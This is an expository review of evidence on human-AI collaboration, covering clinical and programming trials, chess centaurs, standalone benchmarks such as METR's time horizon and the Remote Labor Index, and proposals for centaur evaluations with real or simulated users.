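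In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, an executive at Google, blame the tool's design. They argue that its developers built it to automate the reading of scans, so it could not take in a patient's history, discuss a disagreement or explain why it was unsure, and the radiologist could only side with it or overrule it. They overstate the problem by writing that the radiologists' accuracy "declined", since the study found no significant average change. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every radiologist who saw the AI's predictions saw them in the same form. It did show that bare probabilities would have been useful to someone who knew how to weigh them, so training users might help, as might redesigning the tool.

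Practice may also change how people use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. Radiologists may have learned when to trust the system, or they may have been checking it less carefully; the drop in rejections is consistent with either explanation.

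### Doctors and language models

Unlike the X-ray tool, a chatbot can explain itself and answer questions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, compared with a median of 76 per cent for doctors who had access to it and 74 per cent for those who did not. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

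The doctors did not benefit from GPT-4's help, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than they did with it. This may be partly because the researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when testing it alone, while the doctors wrote their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which also include doctors' attachment to their first impressions.

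In a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the lost benefit by changing how doctors and AI worked together. They customised GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. They tested it with 70 doctors, using the same kind of cases and the same marking scheme. Some doctors consulted the AI from the start, while others first wrote down their own answers, which also measured how doctors performed alone.

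| Trial | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 2 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI gives its view first | 75% | 87% | 85% | 10 | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor gives a view first | 75% | 87% | 82% | 7 | −5 |

The new design produced a substantial gain and removed most of the negative synergy. The paper's abstract gives the AI's solo score as 90 per cent rather than 87, which would make the losses larger, but neither group of doctors differed significantly from the AI alone. This is good evidence that the loss in the first trial was avoidable, but weaker evidence that the custom design explains the improvement. The second trial took place a year later, when doctors may have been more used to chatbots, and a researcher began each session by demonstrating how to enter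 a case.

The transcripts also suggest that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's analysis when it could see them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. This would make the AI less able to correct a doctor's mistakes.

A few trials have found that people and AI together do better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than students without it or the model alone. Autor and Manyika describe an analysis of 2,133 cases in which combining doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models gave correct answers 15 to 20 per cent more often than AI alone. They attribute this to the doctors and the models missing different things.

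The person's expertise also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less-experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Less-experienced doctors have more to gain from the AI's correct answers but may also be less able to recognise its wrong ones.

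None of this shows that hospitals could safely leave diagnosis to a chatbot. People had examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up before GPT-4 was given the cases. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

In software, the best-known experiment found that AI could slow programmers down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programmers listed 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, but tasks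 took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons why AI slowed the programmers down. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up that code. They also had extensive knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

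The trial did not test AI working alone, so it could compare programmers with and without AI but could not measure synergy. METR had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution on these projects but left out necessary tests and documentation. The programmers were therefore probably better at the work than AI alone, which would mean that adding a weaker AI made their performance worse.

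The technology and the way people use it have since changed. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers now took 18 per cent less time to finish tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

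METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

Asking people directly avoids that problem, but they may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. Median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been about AI's effect on their work, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

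As AI improves, it is becoming harder to compare people using AI with people working unaided, because so few programmers will work without it. Agents can now finish many tasks by themselves, which makes it easier to compare people using AI with AI alone, but none of METR's three studies did so.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess is the most familiar example of people and computers working as a team. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than the players' strength or the computers'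 power.

Chess engines kept improving after that result, which people often cited as proof that human-computer teams would stay ahead. Today a player who overrules a leading engine is far more likely to spoil a good move than to fix a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, games at the highest level now nearly always end in draws. Teams seldom played long series of games against engines working alone, so it is hard to say exactly when the human contribution stopped mattering. But chess's version of Licklider's interim, the period when people and computers together did better than computers alone, lasted only a few years or perhaps a couple of decades.

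Other work may not follow the same course as chess, where the player and the engine see the same board and the rules settle what counts as winning. The radiologists had a clinical history that the AI never saw, and the programmers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. Both advantages can disappear if someone gives the AI the missing information, but that is different from making the AI more capable and sometimes takes longer. Agarwal and colleagues note that privacy rules make clinical histories hard to obtain for training AI.

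### What the averages leave out

The formula for *c* and *w* assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Autor and Manyika argue that expert judgment matters most where no single right answer exists, as in planning a lesson or remodelling a kitchen. An AI might design a kitchen that architects admire but that does not suit an owner who cooks for ten people every Sunday. The owner helps decide what a good result would be, rather than correcting a mistake. *AutoAnalysis* includes creative tasks only where researchers could measure performance numerically, and a score from outside judges may not reflect what the owner wanted.

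This gives people a lasting but possibly small role. An AI could interview the owner for ten minutes and then do the rest alone. Whether closer collaboration would produce a better kitchen depends on how much people learn about what they want by reacting to drafts. If they learn a lot that way, an interview at the start can't replace their continued involvement.

The formula also assumes that the person reviews every answer. If the AI decides some cases alone and the person decides the rest, the person cannot change the AI's correct answers, so the team beats the AI whenever the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases handed over, even if the AI is much better overall. In the radiology experiment, people did better than the AI where it was uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing up the cases. Their result supports keeping radiologists but only weakly supports collaboration,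 because under this division the radiologist and the AI would rarely work on the same case.

Most experiments also test whatever tool is available, often with people who have just started using it. Purpose-built teams may do better, and aviation offers a possible example. A head-up display projects flight data into a pilot's line of sight but leaves the pilot to fly the aircraft. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer damaged tails and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane. This suggests that a pilot with a better instrument can outperform a more automated system, although they do not describe a controlled comparison, and pilots may use the two systems in different conditions.

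The benefit a better design could bring depends on how much useful information the person has. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate the best possible combination of each radiologist's unaided judgment and the AI's prediction would be. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination 0.88. That would be a worthwhile improvement in medicine, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal, but a hospital would have to pay for a radiologist's time on every case to get it.

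## How do benchmarks push research towards AI that works alone?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are standalone evaluations, in which no person takes part. Developers who compete for high scores therefore have much more reason to improve what a system does alone than what it does with a partner. There is good evidence that benchmarks leave out collaboration, but it is harder to show how much this changes what researchers work on, because other pressures also favor AI that works alone.

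### How a task becomes a target

Suppose a developer wants to turn the insurance claim for the burst pipe into a benchmark task. In the collaborative version, the householder clarified the goal by leaving out the scratched table, corrected the system midway about the rug, and would probably have read the claim before sending it. All of this causes trouble in a test, because another householder might mention the rug later or not at all, and then two AI systems would not face the same task.

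The developer therefore writes the facts about the rug and the table into the instructions, lets the system run to the end, and compares its total with a figure worked out in advance. This makes the test fair and repeatable, but a system can no longer score points by asking a good question, because the instructions already contain the answer.

Testing people and models separately is also much cheaper than testing them as a team. Researchers can measure the person's solo score, H, once and reuse it for years, so they only need to measure each new model's solo score, A. The team's score, T, depends on both partners, so researchers would have to test people again with every new model.

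Once H is recorded, it becomes the score to beat. Kulveit and colleagues describe a convention in machine learning of treating a problem as solved when the best system surpasses a human baseline by itself. By that convention, a model that scores just below H has failed, even if it would have greatly raised T.

The score can then become a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers can train on similar tasks with automatic scoring instead of the benchmark's own questions.

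Scores also help researchers publish, because a higher number on a familiar benchmark quickly shows that a new method works. Companies use them to sell their models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with its predecessor and rivals on 14 benchmarks, from coding to protein design. The comparison includes no result for people working with the model, so it wouldn't show an improvement in how well the model notices a user's confusion.

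### METR's task-length measure

METR, the organisation behind the programming trials, also publishes one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes people t hours, the curve can be written as:

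P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and k = 1, the agent would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

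A model's time horizon rises when it completes longer tasks that are self-contained, precisely specified and mostly scored by a program. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score, and that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The human times used to measure task length also come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than an expert's. The test therefore leaves out the kind of knowledge that the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial had and their AI tools lacked.

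The scale is uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

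*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements for METR with new tasks, including much longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. This is a step towards testing judgment, but the staff were still scoring what a model produced alone. The result doesn't show whether a METR researcher could have designed a better evaluation with the model's help.

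### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals in those occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a nursing care plan. The model receives a request and any reference files, then produces a finished piece of work. Experts compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. A model therefore scores well by producing polished work in one attempt from a complete request.

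There is some disagreement about what a high score means. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues write in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that models were already near human parity on GDPval, and take this as a sign of "significant potential for augmentation". But in GDPval's main comparison, nobody uses the model's work to do their own job better. OpenAI also estimated how much time and money experts could save by letting a model try first and then reviewing the result. This is closer to a measure of collaboration, although it assumes a simple routine of checking and redoing the work, with no conversation.

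Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index to measure automation directly. Its 240 freelance projects, including animations, product designs and architectural plans, took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

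The client takes no part in the work after giving the brief. The researchers excluded kinds of work that inherently require talking to clients, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also instructed the agents, "Do not ask any questions." A client could have caught some of the reported failures within seconds, such as an eight-second video where the brief asked for eight minutes. The client would email a freelancer who sent that video, but an AI agent that sends it fails the project without a chance to fix it.

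A second measure in the index, which the researchers call "autoflation", shows how completely the format leaves out shared work. It tracks how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects, and counts each project at:

min(cost of the professional's version, cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version)

Suppose a designer charges $200 for a project. An AI produces a flawed draft for $5, and the designer could repair it in an hour for $40, so together they would do the job for $45. But because the AI's draft is unacceptable without the repair, the formula sets the AI's cost to infinity and gives the full $200, with no saving.

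When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the early gain came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Correction midway evidently helped, but the researchers used another AI to provide it rather than a person.

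| Measure | Who clarifies the goal? | Who corrects the work midway? | Who judges the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The task's designers, in advance | Nobody | Usually a program |
| GDPval | The task's writer, in advance | Nobody | Experts comparing finished versions |
| Remote Labor Index | The client, in the original brief | Nobody at first, later a second AI | Evaluators who accept or reject the work |

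The last column shows that a test can depend heavily on human judgment and still not measure collaboration. Developers have an incentive to automate the judging too, but this is difficult. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, while people gave it 6.25 per cent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

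### Do benchmarks really steer the field?

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) state that benchmarks "direct research in the field", and Kulveit and colleagues agree. Both make this argument in position papers, without measuring the effect. A direct test would compare what researchers worked on before and after a benchmark appeared, ideally with a similar field that had no benchmark as a control.

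The best-known study of what machine-learning researchers value, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), is older than today's agents. It analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The papers most often justified their work by its performance, along with qualities such as generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its potential for harm. This supports the idea that better scores bring recognition. But researchers may have motives they don't write down, and people would care about performance even without benchmarks.

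In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with US government data on 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to kinds of work and skills, and human annotators agreed with about 90 per cent of the matches they checked. The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the tasks and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although most of the work in both fields is digital.

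Many of the benchmark tasks involved getting information or working with computers, but very few involved interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers choose what is convenient to test, favouring tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results. This explanation fits the pattern well, but it is an inference. The study counts tasks at a single point in time, so it can't show that the benchmarks came first and the research followed. It also gives tasks from a benchmark that every laboratory uses no more weight than tasks from one that everybody ignores.

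A common cause could explain much of the same pattern. If companies want to sell automation, and training works best where a program can check the answer, they will build autonomous agents and researchers will write benchmarks for them. Changing only the benchmarks might then achieve little. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this view. 230 of its 240 projects are private and people grade the results, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the test. Scores still rose sixteenfold, probably because agents were getting better at this kind of work in general.

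A standalone benchmark doesn't determine how people use the resulting model. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, which classified 52 per cent of tasks as augmentation in 2026, up from 47 per cent a year earlier. In these tasks, people did part of the work themselves, even though developers had tested the models mainly on their own.

It is well established that benchmarks leave out human collaborators, and companies clearly compete on the scores, but the size of the effect on research is unknown. The effect is probably largest in training, where a checker's result directly changes the model, and smaller where a benchmark only measures progress that developers were pursuing anyway.

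### What standalone tests are needed for

Even researchers who care only about collaboration need to know what a model can do alone, because they can't calculate synergy without it. Standalone tests are also the only practical way to check every new version. Grading one model on the private projects of the Remote Labor Index takes up to about 130 hours, at 11.4 minutes for each of three evaluators per project. If professionals did the same projects with the model's help, and it halved their time, the work would take more than 3,300 hours before any grading, and researchers would have to repeat it for the next model. Differences in people's skill would also make the results noisier.

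Some systems will act alone. A driverless taxi has to be safe when nobody is ready to take the wheel, so testing how well it drives with an attentive partner would be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues accept this example but point out that the taxi still shares the road with human drivers and that people monitor the fleet. A company planning to give agents unsupervised access to its accounts also needs evidence of how they perform alone.

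Dangerous abilities need to be tested both with and without a human partner. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators have to consider what a person could do with its help, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk. But if the worry is that an agent might break into other computers without anyone asking it to, testing it alone is reasonable, because the danger is what it could do when nobody is there to stop it. METR gives priority to time-horizon measurements that inform assessments of this kind of risk.

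## How can the quality of human-AI teamwork be measured?

The most direct way to measure teamwork is to have people do a task with an AI system and then to score what they produce together. Researchers call this a centaur evaluation. Such tests are slow and expensive, so most existing tests use a language model in place of the person. This substitution makes tests cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but the results may not hold for real users.

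### Counting the person's time

Haupt and Brynjolfsson base their case for centaur evaluations on the production function, a tool economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out. On their project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, they write it as:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the team's score with AI model i, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. With no person (L = 0), the function gives the AI's solo score, and with no AI (K = 0), it gives the person's. Gain and synergy can both be calculated from these two scores and the team's score. The function also shows how much each extra minute of the person's time adds, which gain and synergy don't show.

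Suppose Model X scores 78 alone and 80 with ten minutes of a person's help, while Model Y scores 70 alone and 85 with the same help. X would rank first on a standalone benchmark, and a company with no one available to help should choose it. But each minute of help adds an average of 1.5 points to Y's score and only 0.2 to X's. If each model improves at a steady rate, Y overtakes X after about six minutes. A company that can provide more help than that can weigh Y's extra points against the helper's wages.

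To compare models fairly, researchers have to hold everything else fixed: the computing budget, the time limit, the scoring rule, the interface, and who takes part and with what training. They could recruit crowdworkers, or a company could give different models to different groups of its users. They could also have human-AI teams attempt an existing benchmark instead of writing new tasks.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson also want persistent leaderboards, where teams would compete as new models and working methods appeared. Teams could share transcripts so that others could learn from them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests that entrants might bring their own person or use people from a common pool. The first option resembles the 2005 chess tournament and would reward the best combination of person, model and method, so a model could come top because its team had an unusually skilled user.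 Assigning people from a common pool at random would isolate the model's contribution, but might not show what an expert could do with it.

The lab does not appear to have released any centaur evaluations of its own. Its undated project page describes its centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared".

### What to measure besides the result

Kulveit and colleagues propose three groups of measures. Team performance covers the quality and originality of the work, how long it took, and how consistent the results are. Outcomes for the person include satisfaction, learning, mental effort, a sense of control, and whether they rely on the AI when they should. Fluency of collaboration covers how much back-and-forth the work needs, whether the partners understand the situation the same way, and how well they recover from misunderstandings.

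For the burst-pipe claim, researchers could check whether the final total was right, whether the householder could handle the next claim with less help, and how many messages it took to establish that the rug had been upstairs. These measures could conflict. An AI that explained every exclusion in the policy would teach the householder more but take longer.

The weight of each measure would depend on the work. Kulveit and colleagues would emphasise smooth turn-taking when two partners write code together, and ease of revision when a person edits the AI's draft. When a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, the most important measures are how many errors the person catches and how long they can stay attentive. Researchers would need to choose the weights before seeing the results, because with this many measures almost any model could come first on one of them.

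Collecting all this for every version of a model would be impractical, so the proposal would involve real people only in the last of its three tiers, after standalone tests and simulated users. That tier would cover both systems close to deployment and fields where nobody yet knows how well human-AI teams perform.

Kulveit and colleagues also outline a first trial, which they have not run. Developers would work on real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects on the website GitHub. There would be four conditions, shown here with invented results:

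| Condition | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 50% |
| AI alone | 60% |
| Developer and AI working at the same time | 68% |
| Developer and AI working at different times | 64% |

With these figures, working at the same time would give a gain of 18 points over the developer and a synergy of 8 points. Its resolve rate would also be 4 points higher than that of working at different times, and researchers could weigh this difference against any extra hours it took.

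Researchers would also check the quality of the code and record when developers accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions, and whether they were right to. This would reveal overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have known. Developers would solve separate problems without AI before and after the session to show whether they had learned anything. One session is probably too short to detect a loss of skill, and a written bug report may contain details that a good partner would otherwise have had to ask for.

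### What existing tests have found

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both edit documents, run searches and send messages at any time. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how results change as the user puts in more effort. ColBench, introduced in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether an agent can find out what a user's request left unsaid. *CollabBench* (2026) pairs agents with partners of different personalities in cooperative games.

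| Test | Task | Who plays the human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym | Plan a trip, review related research or analyse data | GPT-4o, or 99 real people | Share of tasks finished, quality, satisfaction |
| Shen and colleagues | Plan a trip | GPT-4o | Quality of the plan after each round |
| ColBench | Write a short program or a web page | A language model that can see the intended result | Hidden tests of the program, or the page's visual similarity to the target |
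| CollabBench | Fetch household items or cook soup | DeepSeek-V3.1 in various personalities, or 15 real people | Speed or game points, plus ratings of helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy |

In Collaborative Gym's study with real people, users preferred the work they did with the agent to the agent's solo work in 86 per cent of travel plans, 74 per cent of data analyses and 66 per cent of research reviews. The agent working alone had only the user's first request, and users may favour work they helped to make. Shao and colleagues did not test people working alone, so their results show that the teams beat the AI alone but not whether they also beat people alone.

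With simulated users, the result depends on how researchers score unfinished work. When GPT-4o planned trips with a simulated traveller, the finished plans averaged 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.59 when it worked alone. But the pair finished only 74 per cent of the plans within 30 steps, while GPT-4o alone finished 87 per cent. If unfinished plans count as zero, the pair scores 0.49 and GPT-4o alone scores 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the pair still scores higher on this measure, at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

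Shen and colleagues asked whether agents become more useful as users put in more effort. One of their measures, refinement gain, is the best score a plan reaches minus the score of its first draft. In an earlier version of the paper, *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), plans stopped improving after about five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62 alone. With a simulated user, its average score rose from 0.64 for the first draft to 0.67 at the end. GPT-4o's plans ended at 0.48 with a user, below the 0.52 it achieved alone.

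The paper also estimates the effect of users giving up after too many rounds without progress. Claude Sonnet 4's average would fall by 0.14, to 0.53, so an impatient user would get a better plan by leaving the model to work alone. Tests that make the simulated user continue to the end would not measure this effect.

ColBench is a narrower test, in which an agent has ten rounds to reproduce a program or web page that a simulated user can see. The user either answers the agent's questions about it or describes how the agent's attempt differs from it. With a new training method, the small model Llama-3.1-8B matched or exceeded GPT-4o, and the method's success rates were 6 percentage points above those of rival methods. But the simulated user always knows exactly what they want, unlike someone planning a kitchen who discovers what they want by reacting to drafts.

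In CollabBench, giving the simulated partners varied personalities made the games harder. Teams needed 9.3 per cent more steps to fetch the household items, and their cooking scores fell by 23.1 per cent. Some partners hesitated or avoided communicating, and an agent that has practised only with efficient partners may not be prepared for this. Training with the varied partners improved a small model's efficiency by an average of 19.5 per cent and its ratings by 24.4 per cent.

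Unlike these tests, *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how well a model works alone with how well it helps others, across seven work tasks. Each model either did the task itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did it. The models' rankings at doing the work and at advising were only modestly related, and the model that was best at doing the work was not the best adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the other models.

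CentaurBench's results support measuring assistance separately from solo performance. They are weaker evidence about people, because no people took part in the tasks and a panel of language models judged the work. A person might ignore bad advice or ask about it. Despite its name, CentaurBench is not the Stanford lab's project.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, between 31 simulated users and 451 people who worked through 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic users, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

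*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests with simulated users poorly estimated how agents performed with real ones and hid differences between demographic groups. An agent could therefore do well in simulation but fail some of its real users.

Some evidence supports simulation. Shao and colleagues sorted the failures in 150 real and 150 simulated sessions into 26 types, and the types common in one set were usually common in the other (rank correlation 0.80). The rates matched less closely. Communication failures appeared in 65 per cent of real sessions and 80 per cent of simulated ones, while failures to allow for the limits of the available tools appeared in 28 and 13 per cent respectively. Unlike the simulated users, real people also made sure that every task got finished.

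Simulated users therefore seem better at revealing how an agent fails than at estimating how often it will fail with people. They are useful for improving a design, but a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores. Agreement between simulators does little to show that their scores would hold with people. In one of CollabBench's games, scores correlated at 0.82 when two different language models played the partners, but both models could be unrealistic in the same ways.

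Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, emotion, bias and variety, and do not think they should replace real participants. They expect that wider use of simulators will encourage researchers to check and improve them. The two 2026 comparisons with real users suggest that this has begun. However, a test that is easy to run can become standard before anyone has shown that it works.

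### How many people a real test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model raises people's success rate on a task from 60 to 65 per cent. They give one group the old model and another the new one, and each person does one task. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real five-point rise. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

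n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates. With success rates of 0.60 and 0.65, n is about 1,470 per group, or 2,940 people in total. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements take many more people to detect. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would take only about 350 people per group.

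Having each person do several tasks reduces the number of people. If everyone does m tasks, each group needs:

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

The symbol ρ describes how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than results from two different people) to 1 (identical). If each person does ten tasks and ρ = 0.2, each group needs about 410 people, compared with 147 if ρ were 0. The group must be larger because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next, so ten results from one person are less informative than one result from each of ten people.

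A paired design reduces the total number of people further, to n(1 − ρ)/5, or about 235. Each person does five tasks with the old model and five with the new one, so researchers can compare each person's results across the two models, which cancels out lasting differences in ability.

An experiment with more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, offers a realistic price. It paid $15 per task, with a possible bonus of another $15. At the basic rate, the three designs would cost:

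| Design | People | Completed tasks | Basic pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one task per person | 2,940 | 2,940 | $44,100 |
| Two groups, ten tasks per person | about 820 | about 8,200 | about $123,000 |
| Both models, five tasks with each | about 235 | about 2,350 | about $35,000 |

Repeating tasks without pairing reduces recruitment but nearly triples the pay. Recruitment can be a large part of the work. Screening in the same experiment removed about 90 per cent of applicants, and at that rate researchers would have to screen about 29,000 people for the first design and 2,350 for the third.

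The paired figure is based on the assumption that the new model helps everyone equally, and researchers would need more people if the benefit varied. They would also need a variety of tasks, because ten results from one kind of task might not apply to another. What people learn with the first model can affect how they use the second, so researchers have to vary which model people use first.

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a small paired experiment comparing programming with and without AI. Each of 45 programmers did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant Copilot, in varying order, and every problem appeared equally often in both conditions. The success rate was 19 per cent alone and 31 per cent with Copilot (p = 0.007). The experiment could detect this difference with only 45 people because the difference was large and each person worked in both conditions.

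The AI alone solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems, so the teams had a synergy of about 12 points. But Luo and colleagues had kept only the kinds of problem that leading models nearly always failed in mid-2025. Their result shows that teams can solve problems the AI rarely solves alone, but not how often such problems come up in ordinary work. They acknowledge that better models may learn to solve these problems without human help.

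### Whose skill is the test measuring?

One objection to centaur evaluations is that people vary too much for the results to be reproducible. Larger samples and paired designs address much of this problem but require more resources. Kulveit and colleagues add that researchers can study the variation by testing how well an AI adapts to different users. A model that helps both beginners and experts may be more valuable than one that has the same average score but helps only experts.

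Skill at using AI is harder to account for. Riedl and Weidmann found that it differs from skill at working alone, so testing people's unaided ability would not fully measure it. Within one experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to models so that neither model systematically gets the better users. But this does not help when researchers compare separate experiments, or when leaderboard entrants bring their own users.

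Kulveit and colleagues consider measuring this skill a priority. Researchers could first have everyone do a few tasks with the same reference model, then adjust later scores for how well each person did. Familiarity would still be a problem, because someone who has spent a year learning how one model behaves may at first do worse with a better one. Luo and colleagues' participants were all students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, and people with less practice might have gained less.

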